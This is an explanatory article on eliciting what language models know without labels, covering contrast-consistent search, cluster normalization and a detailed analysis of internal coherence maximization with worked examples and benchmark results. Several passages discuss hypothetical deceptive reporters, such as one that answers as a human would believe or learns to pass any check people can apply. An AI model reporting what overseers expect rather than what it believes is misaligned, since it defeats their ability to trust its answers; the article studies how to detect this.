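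Burns also suggested a way to choose between truth and human belief without labels. On questions that only a more capable model can answer, a feature tracking human belief should be uncertain, while one tracking the model's own knowledge should be confident. The confidence term in the CCS loss already favours the more confident feature.

This test would help where people know they don't know the answer, but it would fail on popular misconceptions, where people are confident and wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another way it could fail, in which a human simulator picks one of the possibilities that fit what a person can see and answers as if it were certain. This counterexample concerns a reporter trained to give more varied answers, so it is a weaker objection to looking for features that a model already has. It would become more relevant if developers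 trained a model to pass the confidence test.

### Normalizing within clusters

Some distractors can be removed before training the probe. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel the difference between the true and false answers and keep whatever the two texts share, such as the word "Banana". They then cluster similar averages and normalize the "yes" and "no" activations separately within each cluster.

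For example, suppose that combining "positive" with "Shed" adds 3 along one direction and combining it with "Banana" subtracts 3, with the signs reversed for "negative". Along another direction, truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. The first effect averages zero over all "positive" texts, so ordinary normalization leaves it in place, and it varies more than truth does. Among the "positive" texts in the "Shed" cluster, however, it averages 3. Subtracting that average removes the effect, and truth remains if the cluster has equal numbers of true and false texts.

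On movie reviews with Mistral-7B, the average accuracies were as follows.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization (%) | Cluster normalization (%) | Probe trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | First principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | First principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

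The method recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. It also tended to help on the other models, though not on Phi-2 in the experiment with Alice's opinion. Alice's opinion interfered with ordinary CCS less in these experiments than in those of Farquhar and colleagues, so the size of the original problem depends on the model.

Cluster normalization did not reduce the sensitivity to prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues say that it cannot separate a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. The second limitation probably comes from averaging each contrast pair. People believe one answer in the pair and reject the other, just as one is true and the other false, so averaging cancels the human-belief feature along with truth. The clusters therefore don't isolate that feature, and the normalization doesn't remove it.

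### Adding more consistency conditions

CCS checks only that opposite answers get opposite labels. A stricter method could also require that paraphrases get the same label, as EleutherAI's successor to CCS does, or that "A and B" is labelled true exactly when both parts are. The "Banana" probe would fail the "A and B" check, because its label for a joined statement would depend on the word that followed the statement.

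Checking for logical consistency rules out contradictory labellings, but it can't identify the correct one among the many that remain. Let A be "cats are mammals" and B be "Paris is in France". There are eight ways to label A, B and "A and B", and four of them obey the rule for "and". One of these four labels all three statements False, even though all three are true. In general, *n* logically independent statements have 2<sup>*n*</sup> consistent labellings, and adding statements built from them does not reduce that number.

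Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that richer consistency conditions would exclude random words but not the beliefs of a person or group. A reasonably coherent believer would also reject the negation of a belief and accept its paraphrases. Real people are less coherent, so enough checks might expose some of their mistakes. But a model's representation of the truth may also contain contradictions, so a strict check could reject it too.

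Christiano and colleagues considered a check that goes beyond logic. It compares answers about two nearly identical attempts to steal the diamond, where a person could see the camera tampering in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that case, and the difference might reveal that its answers depended on what a person could see. Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to give answers that pass whatever checks people can apply. They called their argument for this "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might make honest answers much easier to compute than deceptive ones, but no such check is known to work.

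### Does mutual predictability avoid the problem?

Internal coherence maximization scores a labelling mainly by mutual predictability, which is how well the model predicts each label when shown the others. The zero-loss proof does not apply to this score. If the labels came from coin tosses, the theorem's probe could reproduce them with zero loss, but the model could not predict one toss from the rest. Mutual predictability therefore excludes most of the arbitrary labellings that the CCS loss permits. The score also depends on the ordinary meanings of "True" and "False", which helps distinguish a labelling from its exact reverse.

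Mutual predictability does not exclude a wrong labelling that follows a pattern the model can recognize. If the examples label several popular superstitions True, a base model may well predict that the next superstition is True as well. These labels would support one another in much the same way as correct labels do. Mutual predictability therefore favours a feature that the model can easily infer from other labels, rather than one that varies strongly in the activations. It selects truth only if the model can infer truth more easily than the alternatives.

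Labels chosen for consistency can follow a concept other than the intended one even when the intended one is simple, as with the poems about the sun in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Describing the task helps but may not be enough. When Canavan and colleagues asked for the political leaning of statements, every method they tested on that dataset produced labels that matched it. When they asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

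## How does internal coherence maximization search for labels?

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a labelling with a high score. The score rises when the base model can predict each label from all the others and falls when labels contradict one another.

### The score

Wen and colleagues define the score of a labelled dataset *D* as

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

where *P*(*D*) is mutual predictability, *I*(*D*) is the number of contradictions, and *α* is a positive number that sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

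Mutual predictability is a sum over the examples:

*P*(*D*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, all the other examples and their labels)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is an example, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is its label, and *p* is the base model's probability. To compute one term, the algorithm writes a prompt containing all the other examples with their labels, followed by *x*<sub>*i*</sub> without one, and takes the probability of *y*<sub>*i*</sub>. It repeats this for every example. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, call the result a bidirectional variant of the labels' joint log probability, because each label is predicted from all the others instead of only those before it.

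No log probability is above zero, so zero is the best possible value of *P*. If 100 labels came from coin tosses, the model would give each one a probability of about 0.5, and *P* would be about −69. If it gave each label a probability of 0.9, *P* would be −10.5. One label with a probability of 0.01 lowers *P* by 4.6, about as much as 44 labels with a probability of 0.9. The score therefore penalizes exceptions to a pattern, even correct ones.

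The number of contradictions is a sum over pairs:

*I*(*D*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>, *y*<sub>*j*</sub>)

The function *c* equals 1 if the two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. Wen and colleagues introduce *c* as a check that two labels are consistent, which suggests that 1 means "consistent", but they then add up its values to count inconsistencies. The score only makes sense if 1 means "contradictory", since otherwise it would penalize labels for agreeing. The double sum includes every pair twice, once in each order, so a contradictory pair adds 2 to *I*.

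ICM needs this second term because a base model will probably predict True for the next example, regardless of its content, if every label in the prompt is True. Labelling every example True can therefore produce very high mutual predictability while providing no information.

### A worked example with four claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about lying, honesty, hacking tests and writing correct code. The right labels are False, True, False and True. Suppose the consistency rule requires opposite labels for the claims about lying and honesty, and likewise for the claims about hacking tests and writing correct code.

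Suppose also that the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when all four labels are right, 0.95 when all four are True, and 0.6 when all four are wrong. These probabilities are invented, but their order is plausible. A run of identical labels is easy for the model to continue, while the wrong labels are hard to predict because it has learned that people usually approve of honesty and correct code.

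| Labelling | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | *U* with *α* = 1 | *U* with *α* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (False, True, False, True) | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| All True | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |
| Reversed (True, False, True, False) | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |

The all-True labelling breaks the rule for two pairs, which count as four contradictions. With *α* = 1, this penalty is large enough that the correct labelling scores higher. With *α* = 50, the all-True labelling scores higher because its small advantage in predictability outweighs the contradictions. The ranking changes at an *α* of about 18.5.

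The reversed labelling contains no contradictions at all, so only mutual predictability separates it from the right one.

Wen and colleagues always started with *α* = 50. They sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was slow, which they could decide without any correct labels. All three values are above 18.5, so each would favour marking everything True in this example. At *α* = 50, removing a contradictory pair is worth only as much as raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.94.

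These figures depend on summing the log probabilities, as the published formula does. If an implementation averaged them instead, the right labelling would score higher than all True at *α* = 50 (−5.3 against −6.6). Averaging would also make each contradiction matter more as the dataset grew, because the average stays on the same scale while the number of contradictions can keep rising. A value of *α* from one implementation may therefore be a poor choice for another.

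### What counts as a contradiction?

People write the consistency rules, which differ between datasets. For Alpaca, each pair of responses appears in two claims, one that response A is better and one that response B is better. The two claims cannot both be True. The same rule works for pairs of blog posts when the task is to say which one a man wrote.

This rule doesn't prevent both claims from being labelled False. In the four-claim example, labelling every claim False would produce no contradictions under a rule that only forbade two True labels. If this labelling were as predictable as labelling every claim True, it would have the highest score at every value of *α*. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who compared ICM with simpler methods on the same datasets, avoided this problem by marking one claim in each Alpaca pair True and the other False.

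For GSM8K-verification, two solutions to the same problem cannot both be True if their final answers differ. Shrivastava and colleagues describe a further condition, that solutions with the same final answer must get the same label. This is usually right, but it would force a solution that reaches 6 cookies through bad arithmetic to share the label of one that reaches 6 correctly. All the solutions to a problem may also be False, since none may be right, so these rules allow a labelling that marks every solution in the dataset False.

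The rule for TruthfulQA is more troubling. Wen and colleagues write in their blog post that two different answers to the same question cannot both be correct. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments used a rule derived from the golden labels. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they differed.

One question is which city is the biggest in Europe that doesn't host its national government. The answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which all have the same golden label, so the rule allows only two options, marking all four True or marking all four False. A model that has learned only that London is a capital can therefore still label the other three correctly, including Saint Petersburg. The four answers also contradict one another, which may make the all-True option less predictable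 to the model.

For a question with six answers, some right and some wrong, the rule reduces the number of permitted labellings from 64 to two. It doesn't directly reveal which of the two is correct, but it reveals which answers share a label, and that information came from the answer key. The TruthfulQA labels are therefore not fully unsupervised. Wen and colleagues reran the algorithm on a copy of the dataset without labels to guard against using them accidentally. This check might not catch the problem, because the copy could still contain the groups of answers.

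### How the search works

With 2,560 examples to mark True or False, there are 2<sup>2560</sup> possible labellings, a number with 771 digits. ICM can't score them all, so it builds a labelling gradually, using a method similar to simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a general search technique that accepts some changes for the worse, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck on the first reasonable solution it finds.

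The algorithm begins by choosing eight examples and labelling them at random. It repairs any contradictions among them and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an example.
2. Give it the label that the model finds more probable, given all the other labelled examples.
3. Repair any contradictions that result.
4. Compare the new score with the old one, and accept or reject the change.

The search starts with eight randomly labeled examples. On average half of these labels are wrong, and about one run in seven starts with at most two right, but the examples still show the model what kind of text to expect and that the answer should be "True" or "False". Wen and colleagues found that starting with no labels gave almost random results because the model lacked the context to understand the task. When they started with a label for every example, whether random or from zero-shot prompting, the search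 often got trapped near those labels. With only eight, the later labels soon outnumber the initial mistakes.

The algorithm can choose either a new example or one that already has a label, which lets it revisit earlier mistakes. New examples that share a consistency rule with a labelled one get extra weight, for instance 100 times the usual amount. If ten of 2,000 available examples are related to labelled ones, this weighting raises the chance of picking one of the ten from 0.5% to about 33%. After labelling the claim that response A is better than response B, the algorithm is therefore likely to consider the reverse claim soon, while few other labels depend on the first.

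To label the chosen example, the method prompts the model with all the other labelled examples. The prompt leaves out any label the chosen example already has, so an old mistake can't directly support itself, though it may have influenced other labels that now support it.

**Repairing contradictions.** Suppose the algorithm has wrongly labelled True a solution to Beth's cookie problem that ends in 3. It then picks the solution that ends in 6, and the model labels that True as well. The answers differ, so the labels contradict each other. If the algorithm could only accept or reject the new label, it might reject the correct label because of its earlier mistake.

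The algorithm lists all the consistent ways to label the two solutions: only the first is True, only the second is True, or both are False. It calculates *U* for each option and picks the one with the highest value. If the other labels mostly follow correct arithmetic, that option should mark the solution ending in 3 False and the one ending in 6 True. The algorithm then decides whether to accept both changes together. This way, a correct label can survive even if it initially conflicts with several wrong ones.

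Wen and colleagues added this step because, without it, the search left many contradictions in place even though the score penalizes them. The four-claim example shows how this can happen when *α* is large. Even with the repair step, contradictions can remain if the contradictory labels are predictable enough, because the algorithm in the published pseudocode makes a repair only if it raises *U*. But the step does let the search change two related labels at once, rather than one at a time.

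### When the algorithm accepts a lower score

If a change raises the score, the algorithm always accepts it. If the change lowers the score or leaves it the same, the algorithm accepts it with probability

e<sup>*Δ*/*T*</sup>

where *Δ* is the new score minus the old one and *T* is a number called the temperature. A high temperature makes the algorithm tolerant of bad changes. At step *n*, the temperature is

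*T* = max{*T*<sub>min</sub>, *T*<sub>0</sub> / (1 + *β* log *n*)}

with *T*<sub>0</sub> = 10, *T*<sub>min</sub> = 0.01 and *β* = 0.99. At the first step, log *n* is zero and the temperature is 10. At step 1,000, the natural logarithm of *n* is about 6.9, so the temperature is 10 / (1 + 0.99 × 6.9), or about 1.3.

| Step | Temperature | Chance of accepting a fall of 1 (%) | Chance of accepting a fall of 5 (%) |
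|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 61 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 72 | 19 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 57 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 46 | 2 |

Most of the cooling happens in the first hundred steps. After that the temperature falls slowly, and would take about e<sup>1009</sup> steps to reach the minimum of 0.01, so in practice the minimum has no effect. Even late in the search, the algorithm accepts nearly half of the changes that lower the score by 1.

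The significance of a 1-point fall in the score depends on *α*. Under the summed formula with *α* = 50, a new label with a probability of 0.9 changes the score by 50 × log 0.9, or −5.3. If the label had no effect on the others, the algorithm would accept it about 59% of the time at the start and less than 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that a large *α* usually gives better labels but can make the algorithm reject new ones too often.

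New labels do affect the others, though, because each becomes another example in their prompts. Suppose there are already 200 labels and adding one more raises the probability of each from 0.900 to 0.901. The gain is 50 × 200 × log(0.901 / 0.900), or about 11, which more than offsets the 5.3. The decision to accept a label can therefore depend on very small changes in probability across the whole dataset. This is by design, since a good label should make the others easier to predict. But small changes unrelated to the concept, such as those caused by the order of the examples in the prompt, could also affect the outcome.

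*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses a variant of the search to infer the opinions and preferences of particular groups. The variant starts from a random labelling, proposes changes to the labels, and accepts or rejects them at a falling temperature. It repeats the whole search from several random starts and keeps the labelling with the highest score. Repeating the search offers some protection against the traps that Wen and colleagues encountered, and choosing between the results requires no correct labels. However, it helps only to the extent that a higher score means better labels, and each additional search requires more computation.

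### Why the search is slow

To calculate mutual predictability for *k* labelled examples, the algorithm has to run the model *k* times, once for each missing label. It needs a new calculation whenever it considers a change. Labelling the first example takes one run, the second takes two, and so on, so even if the algorithm accepted every label at the first attempt, labelling *n* examples would take

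1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

runs. For 256 examples, this is about 33,000. For 512, it is about 131,000, so doubling the number of labels roughly quadruples the number of runs. The prompts also get longer as the number of labels grows, which means that the amount of text to process rises even faster unless the software can reuse earlier computation.

Wen and colleagues measured an average of 2.0 iterations per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K-verification when labelling 128 examples. One version of their paper calls these iterations "forward passes", meaning single runs of the model, which makes the method appear to need far less computation than it does. On Alpaca, 2.0 iterations per label comes to 256 iterations. If the number of labels grew steadily from 8 to 128, each iteration would need 68 runs on average, for a total of about 17,000, or 136 per label. Zero-shot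 prompting needs one run per label. Repairs raise the total further, because the algorithm must score every option it considers.

Running times are consistent with this. When Shrivastava and colleagues, who had trouble reproducing the published results, ran ICM with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four H200s (high-end data-center processors), labelling 256 examples took hours. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the labelled examples in the next round's prompts, labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes, with up to 128 examples per prompt. The number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues write in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that bootstrapping often gives labels of similar accuracy to ICM's with much less computation.

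In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to only 2,024 moral judgments, randomly sampled from a collection of about 1.7 million, because the method takes so much computation. By the formula above, the sample would need at least 2 million runs and the full collection at least 1.4 trillion.

Another limit is that all the labelled examples have to fit together in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. This is manageable for short claims, but a single example in the data that companies use to train assistants can be thousands of words long, so a prompt may have room for only a few.

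### Replacing prompts with fine-tuning

Wen and colleagues developed a scalable variant for such data. It fine-tunes the model on the other labels instead of showing them in a prompt, so the context window has to hold only one example at a time.

Done exactly, this would be even more expensive than the original. Mutual predictability leaves out one label at a time, so a dataset of 6,000 examples would require 6,000 fine-tuned models, each trained on the other 5,999 examples. The variant saves work by leaving out a whole group of examples at once. It divides the dataset into *F* groups, or folds, and replaces

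*p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, all the other examples and their labels)

with

*p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, all the examples outside *i*'s fold and their labels)

With ten folds of 600 examples, each model trains on 5,400 examples and labels the remaining 600. The approximation ignores any support a label would get from the other 599 examples in its fold. This should matter little when the dataset is large and its labels follow a common pattern, but more when a label depends on a few closely related examples.

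The procedure resembles cross-validation, a standard way to test a model on data it has not trained on. A comment under Wen and colleagues' post describes the general idea as looking for the consistent set of labels with the best cross-validation result. Cross-validation normally judges a model against fixed labels, but this algorithm varies the labels to find ones that a model can learn from one part of the data and predict in another.

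The variant first labels the whole dataset with zero-shot prompting and repairs the contradictions. In each round, it randomly divides the examples into folds, trains one model per fold on all the other folds, and has that model relabel the fold it did not train on. It then repairs the contradictions again, merges the new labels, and trains the main model on them before the next round. With ten folds, each round takes 11 training runs, ten of which can run in parallel. The text accompanying the pseudocode gives the number of runs as the size of the dataset divided by *F*, which would be 600 here, but the pseudocode trains one model per fold.

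Examples linked by a consistency rule always stay in the same fold. If "A is better than B" were in the training data and "B is better than A" were in the fold to be labelled, a model could get the second label by reversing the first. The second label would then look predictable even if both were wrong.

The pseudocode partly undermines this separation. At the end of each round, it trains the main model on the entire dataset, and the next round's models start from that one. A model in the second round has therefore already trained on the old labels of the examples it is about to relabel. If it remembers those labels, it may repeat them, which would make earlier mistakes seem more predictable than they are. Starting each round's models from the original base model would avoid this.

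Repairs are also simpler than in the original algorithm, since calculating *U* for every option would require more fine-tuning. In each group of related examples, the variant finds the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it. This settles both labels in a pair of opposite comparisons, but it may not resolve every contradiction among several solutions to one math problem. For example, if the most confident label is False for a solution that ends in 3, solutions ending in 6 and 12 can each be labeled True without contradicting it, even though they contradict each other. If the most confident label is wrong, the repair spreads the mistake to other examples in the group.

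The variant also drops the step-by-step search. It never calculates the overall score, has no temperature, and accepts every new set of labels. This makes it closer to repeated self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, than to simulated annealing. It begins with zero-shot labels for the entire dataset, the kind of start that often left the original algorithm stuck. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples may average out scattered errors in those labels, but it would probably reinforce errors that follow a pattern.

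## How do the labels compare with human labels on standard tasks?

Wen and colleagues assessed how useful ICM's labels are by training models on them. They fine-tuned the same base model on the same examples several times, changing only the source of the labels, and tested each version on new examples. The results therefore measure the trained models' performance rather than the accuracy of the training labels. These can differ because training tends to average out scattered mistakes but not repeated ones.

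The models were Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K-verification and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. GSM8K-verification and TruthfulQA had 2,560 training examples each, and Alpaca had 2,048. The table gives accuracy on the test sets. Unlike the other training methods, CCS trains a probe instead of fine-tuning the model. The last row is the base model with no additional training.

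| Source of labels | GSM8K-verification (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | Alpaca (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Human labels, one per example | – | – | 65.5 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| None (zero-shot) | 48 | 60 | 50 |

### Golden labels and human labels

ICM came within 1.1 percentage points of the golden labels on both datasets that have them. A gap of 1.1 points is about 33 of the 2,971 test solutions on GSM8K-verification and 11 of the 1,000 test claims on TruthfulQA, so mistakes in the answer keys could affect the comparison. The GSM8K-verification comparison is cleaner, because the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used information from the golden labels.

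How well the labels compare with human labels depends on the model and the amount of data. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of the golden labels when Wen and colleagues used the smaller Llama model. Golden labels also help more when there are more of them. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gained about ten more points from golden labels by using training sets over ten times larger.

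On Alpaca, ICM beat the human labels by 2.5 points. Each human label was a single vote, while the test answers were majorities of four. If a single vote matches the majority 66% of the time, as in the study by Dubois and colleagues, about a third of the training labels would contradict the majority. A model trained on them has to infer the common preference from many individual votes, and an accuracy of 65.5% is close to the rate at which one worker agrees with the rest.

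ICM's labels may have predicted the majority better because they avoided some of the annotators' carelessness and personal taste, since a label that follows no pattern is hard to predict from the others. Training a model on majority votes too would make the comparison more demanding, but those votes would cost several times as much to collect. The lead is also fairly small, at about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. Repeated training runs varied by about 0.7 points, and the choice of test examples adds roughly 1.5 points of uncertainty to each figure. Part of this second uncertainty cancels out in the comparison because both models were tested on the same examples.

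### Labels from GPT-4o, chat models and CCS

Another way to avoid paying annotators is to have a stronger model label the data. Wen and colleagues had OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o label each example ten times, then fine-tuned Llama on the majority answers. They thought GPT-4o had an unfair advantage because it had already been trained extensively on human feedback, but ICM's labels still gave better results on all three datasets.

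ICM's lead over GPT-4o was largest on TruthfulQA, at nine points, but it is also hardest to interpret there, because GPT-4o judged each claim separately while ICM had rules linking the claims, and those rules came from the answer key. On GSM8K-verification the lead was only 1.9 points. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels did about as well as the human ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that commercial models' judgment of helpfulness is limited by the human data they learned from, but the two sets of labels could also have done equally well for unrelated reasons.

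ICM also beat Llama's official chat models by a large margin. Those models were trained on a lot of human feedback, but Wen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this training did not directly cover these tasks. The chat models answered without any examples, while the ICM models were fine-tuned on about two thousand examples of the task. The result is good evidence that a general-purpose assistant doesn't automatically use everything its base model learned, but weaker evidence about the quality of human labels.

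CCS trailed ICM by 10 points on GSM8K-verification, 28 on TruthfulQA and 15 on Alpaca, where it was barely better than guessing. It trailed even though Wen and colleagues helped it by using the correct answers to pick the best layer and to decide which end of the probe's direction meant True.

However, the comparison is also between fine-tuning and a probe, and probes tend to do worse than fine-tuning even when trained on correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues compared the methods more directly on a few other datasets by building a probe based on mutual predictability. This probe did about as well as CCS, and often nearly as well as a probe trained with labels. Some of ICM's lead may therefore come from prompting and fine-tuning rather than from a better way of recognizing correct labels.

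### Predicting an author's gender

None of these datasets shows what happens when people can't do the task, so Wen and colleagues also tested picking which of two blog posts a man wrote. The posts came from the Blog Authorship Corpus, where bloggers had reported their own gender.

The five annotators, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, were all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing. Each labelled 48 training pairs to use as examples in prompts and 100 test pairs to estimate how well people do.

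| Labels or judge | Accuracy on test pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 60 |
| Llama with golden labels | 80.5 |
| Llama with ICM labels | 79.7 |
| Llama with GPT-4o labels | 77.0 |

Prompts with the human labels and chat models with no examples both did worse than prompts with ICM labels. With only 100 test pairs, the human accuracy of 60% could easily be off by ten points in either direction, but that would not close the gap. Combining the annotators' answers probably would not close it either. Their accuracy on the training pairs, 53.8%, fits 129 right answers out of 240 individual labels, so it is probably an average over annotators rather than the accuracy of their majority vote. If the 60% is also an average, and the five annotators made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 68% of the time. Voting would help less if they relied on the same stereotypes.

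The model therefore does outperform the annotators, but ICM may not account for most of the gap. Wen and colleagues reported a zero-shot accuracy of about 65%. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test, they got about 75% with no examples and about 78% with golden (correct) labels in the prompt. They don't know why their figures differ, though the prompt format may be part of the reason. On their figures, the base model was already 15 points better than the annotators before any search for labels, and golden labels added only about three points.

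Gender prediction resembles tasks that nobody can check in an important way, because relying on the annotators' labels would have held the model back. ICM avoided this without seeing the authors' answers. This is hard to show on ordinary benchmarks, where people already do well.

People are bad at guessing a blogger's gender, but bloggers know their own gender and often reveal it, for instance by mentioning a husband or describing themselves in a profile. A base model trained on such text can learn how writing style correlates with gender. If nobody can tell whether a million lines of code are safe, there may be no similar text from which a model could learn to judge this. The experiment shows that a model can apply knowledge that the annotators lacked, but other people had already written down much of what it needed.

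The annotators were also closer to guessing than to being consistently mistaken, so they had no strong wrong belief for the model to copy. A comment under Wen and colleagues' post on the method describes a harder case, where the model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else is true. Every pair in the blog task also has exactly one right answer, and the two possible answers are equally common. Canavan and colleagues warn that datasets with such convenient properties may give overoptimistic results.

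### Could the models have memorized the answers?

The benchmarks were public before Meta trained Llama 3.1, so the model may have read the questions and their answers. ICM would then be recovering memorized answers instead of getting the model to judge new claims. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out, since they had no access to Llama's training text, but they offered four replies:

- Zero-shot accuracy was close to guessing, which would be odd for a model that had memorized the answers.
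- They had turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into True-or-False tasks, so the text differed from the original.
- Earlier work had found that models from Qwen, a Chinese model family, improve on some benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, a sign of leaked test data. Llama models don't.
- ICM also worked on private data used to train Anthropic's assistants, which was not in the base model's training text.

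The first two replies are weak. A model that has memorized an answer may still fail to use it when the prompt is confusing, and ICM is designed to overcome that kind of failure. Changing the format doesn't help much either. A model that remembers that Beth's guests each eat 6 cookies can reject a solution ending in 3 without checking any arithmetic, even if it has never seen that solution. The third reply makes severe leakage less likely but doesn't address whether the model had read a particular question.

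The private data is better evidence because the model can't have memorized its labels. But that data was used to train reward models, where ICM's results against human labels were more mixed. It doesn't show how much of the 77.0% on GSM8K-verification came from memorization.

If the model had memorized the benchmarks, ICM would still have matched golden labels at getting the model to use what it knew, because the models trained on each set of labels started with the same knowledge. But that result would be weak evidence of how ICM would perform on a new problem.

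### Were the baselines too weak?

Wen and colleagues used a carefully written zero-shot prompt that makes base models act like assistants. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in the published code ended with a space. Llama normally treats a space as part of the word that follows it, so a separate space is rare in its input except before a number. When given "The capital of France is" with an extra space at the end, the model began its continuation with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly, and accuracy with randomly labelled examples by more.

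A weak baseline exaggerates how much ICM improves accuracy, but not how close it comes to golden labels. On GSM8K-verification, ICM raised accuracy from 48% to 77.0%, a gain of 29 points, and closed 96% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels. If a better prompt had given 60%, the gain would have been only 17 points, but ICM would still have closed 94% of the gap. The space may also have lowered ICM's own results, since ICM used the same format. The baseline matters more for deciding whether such an elaborate search is worthwhile, especially since much simpler methods perform almost as well on these datasets.

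More troublingly, Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the labels. They ran the official code on 256 examples from Alpaca, with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. The labels' accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the run finished. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given better labels, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

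These are accuracies of the labels themselves, so they aren't directly comparable with the test results in the tables. Wen and colleagues thought their own results looked "too good to be true", and one of them repeated the findings on a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with separate code. That makes a simple programming error less likely, but it doesn't explain why the published code failed for others. Until someone explains that failure, the exact figures for Alpaca and gender prediction are less certain than the small variation between runs suggests.

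### What people still provide

People still write ICM's task description and consistency rules and collect the examples. A reader who had tried to replicate the work commented on Wen and colleagues' post that they thought the consistency rules and words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" accounted for much of ICM's performance.

This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the models trained on human labels got the same task description. But on Alpaca, ICM replaced 2,048 separate human decisions, which can contain information that the description leaves out. For example, a response may be both more helpful and more harmful than the alternative, and "helpful and harmless" doesn't specify which should count for more. Annotators decide this case by case, whereas ICM relies on the base model's interpretation of the phrase, and people may not notice if it differs from theirs. Wen and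 colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

### Later comparisons on other tasks

Two studies from 2026 compared ICM with human labels on moral judgments and on the opinions of particular groups. Alizadeh and colleagues, who had no part in the original work, tested four open models on two collections of moral judgments. On both collections, models fine-tuned on ICM labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on human labels, and on one collection three of the four did slightly better. The two conditions were not quite equivalent, because they describe the human-label models as starting from chat versions and the ICM models as starting from base models. As with Alpaca, the test answers were human judgments.

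Mahbub and colleagues tested newer models as well, including Qwen-3 and OLMo-3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They put the labels in prompts instead of fine-tuning on them, and used each group's majority answer as the golden label. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the results were close:

| Task | ICM labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a country's survey answers | 71.7% | 71.2% |
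| Predicting the survey answers of US political groups | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Choosing the response that a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Writing answers that represent a political group (score out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

For the other five models, ICM labels matched the performance of golden labels less reliably. On the countries' survey answers, ICM labels generally gave these models only half to two-thirds of the improvement that golden labels gave. The smallest OLMo model did worse with ICM labels than with no examples on three of the four tasks. The study is only partly independent, since Shi Feng worked on both it and the original paper.

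A less favourable result comes from some of the original team. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built tests of chat preferences, mathematics and code that a model could not solve just by remembering its training text. They measured how much of the gap each method closed between a weak model and a stronger model trained on correct labels:

gap recovered = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

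If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 64% recovers 0.2 of the gap. Most of the existing methods tested recovered about that much. On chat preferences, the best of four methods recovered 0.23 after two researchers had spent seven days tuning them. One of the four was a form of unsupervised elicitation that started from zero-shot labels.

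This is far below the 0.96 on GSM8K-verification, even allowing for the different starting point. But the strong model had only four billion parameters, some of the test data was deliberately different from the training data, and the method wasn't the full ICM search, so it's unclear which of these made the difference. AI agents working on the same problem got much more out of the same strong model. They found a training method that recovered 0.97 of the gap on chat preferences, although they could use the weak model's labels and check their test scores as often as they liked.

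## Which parts of internal coherence maximization produce its results?

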